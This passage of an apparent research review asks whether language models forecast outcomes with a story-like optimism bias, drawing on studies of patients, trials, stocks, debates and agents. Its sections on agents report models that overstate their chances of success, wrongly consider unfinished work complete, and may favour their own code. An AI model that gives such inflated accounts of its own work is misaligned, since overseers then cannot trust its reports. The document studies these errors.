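Post-training lowered the score of all five Qwen models and raised the score of all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more heavily and Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness, but they have not tested this. They also describe Qwen's post-training as compressing the bias, which fits three of the five pairs. The exceptions are Qwen3-4B, which went from almost perfect complementarity to −15.5, and Qwen3-1.7B, which moved further below zero.

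The base models' scores call for particular caution. The prompt contained about 1,000 tokens of instructions, which base models have had little training to follow. About 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were in a usable format, and only 11% of those from the Mistral base model. A model that ignored the question and always answered 33 would have a Skew of −34, almost the same as the smallest Llama base model's, so that model's score could reflect a habit of giving certain numbers rather than pessimism about the outcomes.

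The result's implications for fiction depend on how one interprets Skew. If it measures optimism, as its authors propose, then pretraining did not make these models optimistic in general. Six of the base models have positive scores and five have negative ones, although pretraining collections of this kind usually contain plenty of stories. Post-training would then determine whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic, and it could reverse any influence fiction had.

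If Skew measures only how far a model's probabilities for an outcome and its opposite are from summing to one, the experiment shows that post-training changes that sum. A base model could still have learned from novels to expect success, and Skew would not detect it. The experiment doesn't support fiction as the main cause under either interpretation of Skew. It can't rule that out either, because the model families differ in their pretraining text and nobody varied the amount of fiction.

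Cho and Koshiyama have released the models' responses, so other researchers could calculate the combined estimate of success for each base and chat model. If that estimate consistently rose after post-training, it would be much better evidence that assistants learn to be encouraging about people's chances.

### Making an outcome desirable

Researchers can also test for optimism by fixing the odds and changing only how good the outcome would be. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. A typical prompt stated that, in 100 simulated draws from an urn, the average probability of picking a blue ball was 50%. Depending on the version, picking a blue ball would be anything from very good to very bad for the person in the scenario. Other scenarios involved hurricanes,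 American football and quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter novels. An unbiased model should answer 50% every time.

When the stated odds were 50%, only two models showed a clear pattern of wishful thinking, and only when the prompt gave them a character to play. Sonnet 3.7, playing a person who cared about a football match, gave a very desirable result a 66.5% chance and a very undesirable one 40%. DeepSeek V3 showed a similar pattern for quidditch, with 62.5% and 33%. Neither model showed this pattern in the urn scenario.

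In a second experiment, the researchers used only the urn and increased the number of models to ten. Some prompts told the model to let its character's emotions guide the answer and added that the character felt really hopeful. With these prompts, three models gave wishful estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, put the chance of a very desirable draw at 61.5% and that of a very undesirable one at 38.5%. Three models also gave estimates above 50% when the outcome did not matter to the character, and some of their replies mentioned feeling optimistic.

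This design measures optimism because it compares the same event under different stakes. The results, from models that date from early 2025, suggest that models can give optimistic estimates when playing a hopeful person but don't do so by default. A football fan in a story would expect their team to win, so a model that plays the fan well should give a high probability. That fits the idea that a prompt can shift a model towards story-like text, and it makes role-play a poor guide to how the model answers ordinary questions. The prompts also stated the probability, so the models had little to estimate. A bias towards good outcomes might have a larger effect when a model has to work out the odds itself.

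### Patients and clinical trials

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol written descriptions of patients with five kinds of cancer, drawn from two large groups, and asked it to predict survival over time. Its average predictions matched the real survival curves well for the first three years in one group and the first five in the other. After that, it increasingly underestimated survival for nearly all the cancers in both groups. A bias toward happy endings should instead make a model overestimate survival, as medical dramas do.

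Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, because one group's records are private. The direction of the error does not seem to come from the patients either, because a conventional statistical model trained on patient data from the same groups overestimated survival in several cases where GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated it. One possible cause unrelated to stories is that cancer treatment has improved, so older medical text may describe shorter survival than recent patients can expect.

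*MedJev* (2026) reports a much larger error in the same direction. A medical model gave patients an average 31.2% chance of dying in hospital, and 2.6% of them died. Its calibration error was 28.6 points, the same as the gap between those two figures. If the model had overestimated death in some risk groups and underestimated it in others, the calibration error would have been larger than the gap, so it must have overestimated death in practically every group. The same model was well calibrated on medical exam questions, so good calibration on questions with known answers did not predict good calibration on forecasts about patients.

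GPT-4o looks just as pessimistic in a study of intensive-care patients with kidney failure, but the wording of the prompt could be responsible. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave it notes from each patient's first day and asked it to answer "Yes" if the note suggested that the patient was at risk of dying in hospital, and "No" otherwise. It answered "Yes" for 93% of the patients who died and 87% of those who survived. Most intensive-care patients with failing kidneys are at risk, including those who recover, so many of the apparent errors may be correct answers to that question.

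Models may also react more strongly to bad medical news than to good. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that strong evidence of worsening moved risk estimates by almost 20 percentage points more than matched evidence of improvement. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much room each estimate had to move. By contrast, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), an older model choosing between two slot machines learned more from good news than from bad about the machine it had picked, and more from bad news than from good about the other machine. Neither pattern proves that the estimates were wrong. In medicine, for example, one dangerous sign can reasonably outweigh one reassuring sign.

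Clinical trials have clear outcomes against which to check models' estimates. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) asked four recent models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials ran to completion.

| Model | Average forecast | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | −9.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | −8.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | −6.0 |
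| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | −4.0 |
| Trials that were completed | 75.4% | |

All four models were too pessimistic. A forecast based on the earlier trials in Fezzi's data, 84% of which had finished, would have been too optimistic.

Most of these trials had ended before the models' training did, and the training data evidently covered many of them. The models could give the exact registry number of 43% to 69% of the trials when shown only the design. Their recall was also too pessimistic, since 30% to 53% of the trials that a model recalled as having stopped early had in fact finished. Some of the pessimism may therefore come from faulty recall rather than a general view of how trials go.

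Completing a trial also doesn't mean the drug worked. A trial can run to its planned end and show that the treatment does nothing, and poor results or futility accounted for only about 16% of the early stops in the full data. A rival to the fiction hypothesis is that models should overestimate the success of experiments because scientists publish positive results more readily than negative ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues for this and proposes a test on 200 to 500 clinical trials but does not run it. Fezzi's forecasts tend to be too pessimistic, but they concern whether trials finished, so the hypothesis about successful results is still open.

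Together, the studies of patients and trials are fairly good evidence against a general happy-ending bias. They are weaker evidence against other effects of fiction, because a model that had learned from stories to expect frequent dramatic events would also predict too many deaths.

### Start-ups and shares

Models have both overestimated and underestimated young companies' chances of raising money. *PHBench* (2026) tested whether models could predict which products launched on the website Product Hunt would lead to a Series A investment, usually a start-up's first large funding round. Only 0.78% did. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average probability of 1.3%, about 1.7 times the true rate, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.5%, about 0.6 times the true rate. The paper suggests that changes in post-training may have overcorrected earlier overconfidence. However, the prompts included a hint about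 the base rate, so the averages partly reflect how each model used it.

Many tests of business judgment cannot detect optimism because they only measure how well a model ranks its options. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) had models compare 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, two at a time, before anyone knew how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the actual results, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for human evaluators. But a model that overestimated every project's chances by a factor of two would produce the same ranking as a model with accurate estimates.

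In finance, the clearest sign of optimism comes from an older model. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that the model's forecasts of share returns were higher than both past and later returns. When they asked for a range of likely returns, the answers were pessimistic about extreme outcomes. The model also gave too much weight to recent performance, as people do.

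Newer models look less optimistic about company profits. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), the models' earnings forecasts fell on average at the 43rd percentile of professional analysts' forecasts, slightly below the median. These percentiles don't measure accuracy against actual earnings, so if the analysts were too optimistic, the models could be too, by a little less.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. Claude recommended buying in 1,089 of 1,109 cases. When the market had risen over the previous month, Claude's recommendations were right 48.1% of the time, although 53.2% of all recorded prices rose over the following month. When the market had fallen, they were right 62.8% of the time, close to the overall rate of 61.9%.

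Almost constant buy recommendations don't show that the models were too optimistic, because a recommendation doesn't give a probability. A forecaster who gave every stock a 53% chance of rising would be well calibrated in that market and would still recommend buying each time. Claude's low success rate shows that the stocks it called on those days did worse than average, but not what chance Claude gave them of rising. The models were also no more bullish than Zhang, who ran the system and made 830 buy calls and 3 sell calls.

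### Models' forecasts of their own success

Models are most clearly overoptimistic about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. That is an overestimate of about 51 percentage points, many times larger than any of the errors about clinical trials. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Its estimates were still informative. When one solved conjecture was paired with one unsolved conjecture, the model had given the solved one a higher probability about 71% of the time.

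All 87 estimates were 50% or higher, so the result may not apply to problems the model expected to fail on. But overconfidence also appears on easier tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models saw the results of their earlier attempts, half of which had failed, and still predicted success more than half the time. Several large models responded to the failures by accepting fewer tasks, even though their stated chances of success hardly fell.

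These errors are in the direction we would expect from a happy-ending bias, with the model as the main character. Post-training that rewards confident answers could also explain them. For the conjectures, there is an even simpler possible explanation: the model may underestimate how hard open problems are. It would then be just as optimistic about a human mathematician who tried to solve them.

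## Do models expect the central person in a plan to succeed?

If the story convention that the central character succeeds biases models, then with the same facts, they should give a person a higher chance of success when the prompt follows that person than when the person is in the background or the question is about a process. This prediction is more specific than one of general optimism.

### Changing only the viewpoint

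Suppose Ana and Ben are the last two candidates for a job, and one of them will get it. A researcher writes two accounts of the interview day, one following Ana and the other following Ben. Both accounts give the same facts about both candidates. The model estimates Ana's chance of getting the job from each account.

If the estimate of Ana's chance is 58% when the account follows her and 46% when it follows Ben, the change in viewpoint shifts the estimate by 12 percentage points. The researcher can measure this shift without knowing Ana's real chance, because it is the same in both versions and at most one of the estimates can be right.

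Viewpoint can carry real information, though, because people write more about winners. An account that follows Ana is therefore weak evidence that Ana got the job. Researchers could remove this clue by stating in the prompt that a coin toss decided whom to follow. Accounts also tend to describe the plans and hopes of the character they follow, so both versions would need to include the same ones.

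It also matters who the central person is. The table shows how each explanation, acting alone, should change a forecast of success when a background person becomes the central one.

| Explanation | The user ("I") | The model ("you") | A stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story convention | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Flattery of the user | Higher | No change | No change |
| Poor self-knowledge | No change | Wrong in either direction | No change |
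| Rewards for confident answers | No change | Higher | No change |
| Optimistic human plans in the training text | Higher | Higher | Little change |

Only the story convention predicts that a model will forecast clearly higher odds of success for a stranger, so the best test would use strangers like Ana and Ben. Most of the published evidence, however, is about the model itself.

### Forecasts about other people

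The closest experiment to this test is now dated. In *The Futures Too Bright*, presented at the International Conference on Information Systems, Liu and Kirshner (2024) reported that GPT-4 was markedly too optimistic when it forecast outcomes for individual people. The optimism shrank when they kept the data and conditions the same but made the subject of the forecast non-human. Further variations suggested that part of the bias came from GPT-4's ability to build a positive narrative from the qualitative information in the prompt.

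We would expect that last finding if story patterns were responsible. Flattery is a less natural explanation because the forecasts were not about the users. But post-training may also teach a model to describe people favorably in general, which could also explain the finding, since that habit need not extend to machines.

Replacing a person with a non-human subject changes the viewpoint, but it can also change what the same numbers mean. A run of rising marks suggests that a student is learning, while a run of rising output from a machine may be chance. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Models can also be too optimistic without a person at the centre, since Chen and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of share returns.

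Cho and Koshiyama tested two newer models on OptimismBench scenarios reworded from "A person is considering" to "You are considering" and "Your friend is considering". Skew moved by less than 2 points, which they took as evidence that the models' apparent optimism does not come from a tendency to please the user.

The result is little evidence about whether models expect central characters to succeed, because Skew only measures how far the probabilities of success and failure are from summing to 100%. Suppose a model gives "a person" a 55% chance of success and a 55% chance of failure, then gives "your friend" 65% and 45%. The model rates the friend ten points more likely to succeed and ten points less likely to fail, but Skew is +10 in both cases. The small change in Skew does show that the sum of the two probabilities hardly depends on whom the scenario is about.

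Even with a better measure, the rewording would not test the convention, because the person considering the decision is the central character in all three versions. It is also a doubtful test of flattery, because "you" in a prompt refers to the model. A user hoping for encouragement would write "I am considering".

Other studies show that viewpoint can affect a model's judgment, although they do not measure chances of success. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested models on real online arguments where it was known whether a reply had changed the original poster's mind. When models played the poster, they made varied errors, and some were too easily persuaded. When they judged the same cases as observers, every model too often predicted that the poster would not change their mind. The role alone was therefore enough to change the predictions. But changing one's mind is neither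 a success nor a failure, so the study cannot show whether models favour the character they play.

In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous social situations. They agreed with the narrator's reading in 13 of 36 responses when the account was in the first person and in 7 of 36 when it was in the third person. A gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. If the gap is real, flattery explains it as well as the story convention does, because the first-person narrator was also the user.

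Flattery may matter most when people ask about their own lives. Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, found that people were positive about their personal futures and that three models matched the emotional tone of the prompts. A model that replies hopefully could easily also give a high probability, though the two are different. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tests whether models agree less with a belief when "they" hold it than when "I" do. Researchers could partly control for flattery by rewording forecasting questions in the same way. If a founder's odds fell when "my company" became "their company", with the founder still the central person in the plan, flattery would be a likelier cause of the higher odds than fiction conventions.

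### Both sides expect to win

Researchers can also make the model itself the central character. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, included an optimism test that compares a model's answer about an abstract manager with its answer about itself. They found each of their 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models they tested, all now old. But the model and the manager may have different chances of success, so different answers are not necessarily an error.

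A debate avoids that problem because exactly one side can win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on six policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately placed a bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

| Average confidence | After opening speech | After closing speech |
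|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against an identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, with the chance stated as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The correct average is 50% regardless of who won, so in debates between different models the average estimate was about 23 points too high at the start and 33 points too high at the end. In 61.7% of those debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, with an average starting estimate of 43% against its own copy. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

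Flattery is an unlikely cause, because the bets were private and no user had a side. Human text is a more likely one. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters, who put their own chances at about 65% on average, and a model could learn that confidence from text by people who argue professionally or competitively. They also cite research showing that preference training makes models favour ratings of about 7 out of 10. A model with that habit would give 70% for almost anything, including a stranger's chances. Stating the 50% figure removed the average excess at the start, which is more consistent with a default number than with firm confidence of winning.

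The later rise in confidence is harder to explain. Each model bet before seeing its opponent's latest speech, so it had read one speech of its own and none of its opponent's after the openings, and three of its own and two of its opponent's after the closings. Confidence rose as this text became more balanced, even when the prompt had stated the correct odds. It should have fallen if models were simply persuaded by what they had read.

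When Prasad and Nguyen described the opponent as highly skilled, models still started out 63.9% confident of winning, and their confidence rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. The models may have expected to prevail as underdogs, or they may have largely ignored the opponent. To separate these explanations, a third copy of the model could read the same speeches without debating and estimate each side's chance of winning. The debaters' role would explain their overconfidence if this spectator gave each side about 50% while the debaters gave themselves 75%, but not if the spectator also overrated whichever side had spoken last.

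### Will the agent finish the job?

Researchers can measure overconfidence without an opponent by studying AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code.

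| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The models' confidence fell during the work and recovered at the end. This may reflect a story arc in which a fall is followed by a rise, but the models could also have been less confident because the code was still unfinished. The drop in confidence was almost useless for predicting whether a task would succeed, because it was similar in size on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

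The estimates made after the code was finished are some evidence against the central-character explanation. They came from a copy of the model that had not written the code and was given it as a proposed change to review. That copy was closer to a bystander than to the central character, but it was still overconfident by 34 to 55 points.

Kaddour and colleagues also had two of the models rate code from their own family and from the other's on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own code a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's code higher, and GPT solved more of the full 100 tasks, so better code from GPT could explain the ratings without any self-preference. Kaddour and colleagues instead interpret them as self-preference in GPT and its opposite in Gemini.

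An agent may judge its own work differently while doing it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ten older models estimated their chances of success after every step of up to 500 programming tasks. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, whereas the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that watched half-finished work lost confidence. This fits the central-character convention, under which the worker should be more optimistic than the onlooker, but the two studies used different models and tasks. It would be better to ask the worker and a fresh copy the same question at the same point in the same run.

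Rewards for confident answers could explain much of the models' overconfidence, but it affects their decisions as well as their tone. In another experiment in the same study, models accepted or declined paid tasks, earning a dollar for success and losing one for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. If they had only been overstating their confidence, they could have declined the tasks they were likely to fail.

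A model that judges its own chances poorly can seem overoptimistic even without a general tendency to overestimate success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks before training it to judge its chances. When set to always choose its most likely output, the model put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the start of every task. It completed about 20% of tasks in the main test, so 50% would be about 30 points too high as a forecast. But the model was probably just giving a default answer, which would be far too low on easy tasks with a 90% success rate.

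This suggests a check for the larger models. If their overconfidence comes from a default answer, it should shrink as tasks get easier and turn into underconfidence on tasks they nearly always complete. If it comes from a belief that the central character wins, their estimates should stay above the true success rate wherever that rate is below 100%.

### How long will it take?

Recent agents overestimate how long they will take to finish tasks. People who imagine a plan going smoothly tend to underestimate, and a model that cast itself as the hero of its own plan should do the same. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had three agents predict how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to programming and research, then timed the agents in separate runs with no time limit.

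| | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical forecast divided by actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | About 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 |

An earlier study, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), found a larger error. Four families of models overestimated durations by a factor of four to seven across 68 tasks, predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds.

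These estimates plausibly come from human documents. Models are trained on many accounts of how long people take to write a program and few of how long a model takes. This could hide a planning fallacy copied from people. If a programmer plans an hour for a job that takes two, a model that repeats the estimate and finishes in ten minutes will look pessimistic, even though the estimate was optimistic for the programmer.

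The runs also ended whenever the agent considered itself done, so an agent that wrongly believed its work was complete would stop early and finish sooner than it had forecast. In a preliminary study of rebuilding programs from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Both overrated the quality of the result by about 20 percentage points. Some of the apparent pessimism about time may therefore be overconfidence about the work, and finishing the job properly could take longer than forecast.

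Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran something close to a viewpoint swap. In 4,100 sessions, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer, so the models don't simply repeat human times as their own. For one large program, Fable estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a human, roughly two years of full-time work.

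The models' explanations resembled those of the students in Buehler's experiments, who thought mostly about the steps ahead and rarely about past experience. The models listed the technical steps when forecasting their own completion times, but when forecasting a human's, they sometimes named the person who first wrote the program and so drew on a real case. They still usually overestimated how long they themselves would take, so thinking through a plan step by step does not always make a forecaster too optimistic.

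The comparison between "you" and "a frontier AI agent" is the most direct test of how models treat the central character. Both models estimated that they would be slightly faster than the other agent. That is consistent with the convention, but merely replacing "complete" with "finish" also shifted the estimates by 7% to 11%. The models may also have been right, since Fable 5 and Sol could well be faster than the kind of system "a frontier AI agent" suggests. Asking about "another copy of you" would remove that uncertainty, because both copies should take the same time.

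## Does a coherent story make an outcome seem likelier to a model?

In a well-made story, each event leads to the next, and the ending settles whatever is still open. A model that applied these conventions to forecasts could give a detailed chain of events a higher probability than one of the events in it, an error that people also make, known as the conjunction fallacy. It could also overestimate how often unresolved matters, such as lawsuits or peace negotiations, end before a deadline.

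### Five likely steps

Suppose a company plans to reopen a closed factory by December. It must get a permit, borrow money, repair the machines, hire workers and pass a safety inspection. Each step has an 80% chance of happening in time, provided that the earlier ones have. The chance that the factory reopens on schedule is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A model might answer 70% because each step sounds likely and leads naturally to the next. Adding a sixth step with the same odds could make the plan more convincing, but would cut its chance of success to 26%.

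A model can give an answer that is far too high without breaking the conjunction rule. If it gives 70% to the five steps together and 70% to the reopening, the two answers are consistent, but both are more than twice the true figure. Checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent can therefore catch only part of this error.

In many cases where the factory misses its date, the company will still be waiting for a permit or an inspection in December. A novel would be unlikely to end there. A model biased towards tidy endings would therefore underestimate the chance of this outcome and overestimate the chances of both clear success and clear failure, whereas a bias towards happy endings would raise only its estimate for success.

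### Combinations and mounting evidence

OptimismBench includes two tests of coherence besides Skew. Cho and Koshiyama used 50 items to check whether models rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts, and 96 items to check whether a model's estimate moves steadily in one direction as evidence for that direction builds up. The table shows how often five models failed these tests in English.

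| Model | Rated a combination above one of its parts | Moved the wrong way as evidence mounted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

Cho and Koshiyama report a failure rate of 27% to 47% for mounting evidence, but the 47% figure comes from Gemini in Japanese. They tested three of the models in ten languages.

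The low rates for combinations are evidence against the simplest version of the story error, but the test is small. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per model, so Mistral's 10% may be only two failures. People also make this mistake much more often when a cause or motive connects the events, so a test of how stories affect judgment would vary that connection.

Models may also do well because they have seen the standard problems. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, OpenAI's o1 answered an altered version of the Linda problem with the textbook solution to the original. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev was right in all 500 runs of a similar problem about a person's job and activism, but wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version, giving the correct answer a probability of less than 3%.

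The failures with mounting evidence are harder to interpret. The number of items fits 24 sequences of four items, each with three steps, so a failure rate of 33.3% would mean an average of one wrong step per sequence. All five models are close to that rate, possibly because some sequences are ambiguous. Cho and Koshiyama suggest instead that post-training corrects one-step probability rules more readily than it teaches consistent updating over several steps.

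Another possible explanation is that the model has learned a pattern from fiction, where a long run of good news often comes just before a setback. Such a model would tend to lower its estimate near the end of a favourable sequence, whereas random variation would spread moves in the wrong direction evenly across the sequence.

### Incoherence without a plot

Older models gave inconsistent probabilities even for events with no plot. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to estimate probabilities for 24 pairs of events in 2025, half about English weather and half about politics and society. They then combined the estimates in ways that should give zero. For example, the chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain, minus the chance of rain or cold, should be zero.

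The answers often failed to cancel, much as people's do, although the larger model in each family was more coherent. Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgment in which each answer is a compromise between an estimate and a starting assumption, here 50%. If the estimate gets 80% of the weight, then:

Answer = 0.8 × estimate + 0.2 × 50%

An estimate of 1% becomes an answer of 10.8%, and the factory's 33% becomes about 36%. In the weather example, the two chances on the left would total 10 percentage points more than the one on the right.

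This is an alternative to the story explanation because it makes models overestimate the probability of any unlikely scenario, even a dull one. But an equal pull on all answers doesn't change their order, so this alone would not make a combination of events seem likelier than one of those events.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models can tell improbable events, such as filling an old sweater with leaves to replace a pillow, from impossible ones, such as filling it with water for the same purpose. The models did significantly worse when the possible event was unusual or when the words' associations were misleading. The paper suggests that they may rely on how typical an event is and how closely its words are related. A coherent story is full of related words, so this reliance could make its events seem more likely to a model.

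### Adding one sentence

Cho and Koshiyama also added a single favourable or unfavourable sentence to their scenarios. Favourable sentences raised estimates of success by 13 to 15 points, and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions, which they call "narrative susceptibility", was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

But the added sentences contain evidence. In one pair, a start-up's founder either has ten years of industry experience or has never run a start-up. Suppose a model gives the experienced founder a 60% chance of success and the inexperienced one 40%. That 20-point gap would be right if the experienced founder's odds of success were 2.25 times as high (3 to 2 instead of 2 to 3). Nobody has checked how large the gap should be in these scenarios, so the shift may be a correct response to the evidence.

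The favourable sentences may also have had more effect because they gave stronger evidence. In one pair, the favourable fact is that a start-up has kept several customers through multiple contracts. The unfavourable fact is that expenses have grown almost as quickly as revenue, which is mild bad news at most.

Shifts of this size are also common when the prompt doesn't mention a founder or plan. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model set-ups on everyday situations, adding sentences that people had already labelled as making a conclusion more or less likely. On average, one sentence moved the probability 16 to 29 points in the labelled direction. The equivalent figures for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet are about 10 and 13 points, which are half of the gaps above.

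Jhang also found that most of the set-ups moved less when the prompt attributed the new information to "someone" instead of presenting it as something learned. This is sensible because hearsay is weaker evidence. The labels give only the direction of the expected change, not its size, so these results cannot show whether the models moved too far.

### Drama without information

A better test would make a description more dramatic without making it more informative. Researchers could ask a model to forecast whether real restaurants stayed open for three years. One version of each restaurant's description would add that thunder shook the windows as the owner first unlocked the door. Another would add a sentence of the same length saying what time the owner unlocked it. Neither detail has any real bearing on whether a restaurant survives, so the average forecasts for the two versions should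 match.

Researchers could test coherence separately from drama by presenting the same facts about each restaurant both as a connected account and as a shuffled list. Because the outcomes are known, they could also see which version led to more accurate forecasts.

The dull sentence is needed because irrelevant information can change a judgment by itself. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a paper on how narratives shape beliefs, cites several studies of this "dilution effect", in which people give less weight to useful evidence when it comes with useless detail. If models do the same, adding any sentence might move a forecast towards the middle.

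No published experiment on models' forecasts appears to have used this control. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) comes closest. It added irrelevant filler to multiple-choice legal questions to imitate how people without lawyers describe their problems, and this changed the ranking of the models. But the filler was not dramatic, and the test measured right and wrong answers rather than probabilities.

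### Narrative bias in finance

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists narrative bias among five failures that can make financial models look better than they are. It defines narrative bias as producing coherent causal explanations that the evidence does not justify. For example, a model might summarise a company's earnings call as a simple story of growth and leave out scattered warning signs.

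They argue that the cause is next-word prediction, which rewards fluent and consistent text over faithful accounts of conflicting signals. This is only partly convincing, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the text people wrote, including cautious analysts' notes and conflicting accounts. A model would learn to produce overly neat stories only if its training text were already too neat, or if post-training favoured such answers.

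Kong and colleagues measured how researchers deal with bias. Each of the five failures was discussed in no more than 28% of the 164 conference papers they reviewed on language models in finance. They also surveyed researchers and practitioners, and 74% of the 50 who answered all the required questions said that ready-made tools for evaluating bias were scarce or did not exist. Neither result shows how often models have a narrative bias or how large it is.

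Their evidence about models comes from earlier studies, including one in which summaries of neutral or negative text tended to be more positive than the originals. Such a summary could mislead someone who uses it to make a forecast. But a neat explanation can also accompany an accurate forecast.

Kong and colleagues propose giving a model scrambled or irrelevant information and checking whether it still produces a detailed causal story or a confident trade. Like the thunderstorm test, this would separate the effect of a story from the effect of evidence.

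### Asking for a forecast as a story

In the research so far, the story comes from the user or the evidence, but researchers can also ask the model to write one and read the forecast from its plot. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, tried this in 2023 by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022, including the Academy Awards. Both models' training data officially ended in September 2021.

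One prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. GPT-4 received each prompt 100 times, and the table shows how often it named the real winner.

| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor | 25% | 100% |
| Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress | 35% | 99% |
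| Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the improvement came from getting GPT-4 to answer at all. When asked directly about the best actor, it declined to predict in almost half of runs and named several people in another 26%. It named one person in only about 26 runs, and 19 of those answers were correct (73%). For best actress, 13 of the 59 direct answers that named one person were correct (22%), so the 42% with the story was still an improvement.

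Stories also made the answers more uniform, whether or not they were correct. GPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons as best supporting actor in 21% of its direct answers and 83% of its stories, but Simmons lost. Running a prompt 100 times measures a model's consistency more than its accuracy, and there were only five awards to predict.

The results for economic data were weaker. Both models refused to forecast inflation when asked directly. When GPT-4 wrote a lecture by an economics professor, its figures were mostly wrong. When it wrote a speech by Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, its range of answers included the public's expected inflation rate in every month, but actual inflation was at the edge of the range in eight of them. Adding news of Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not clearly improve the forecasts.

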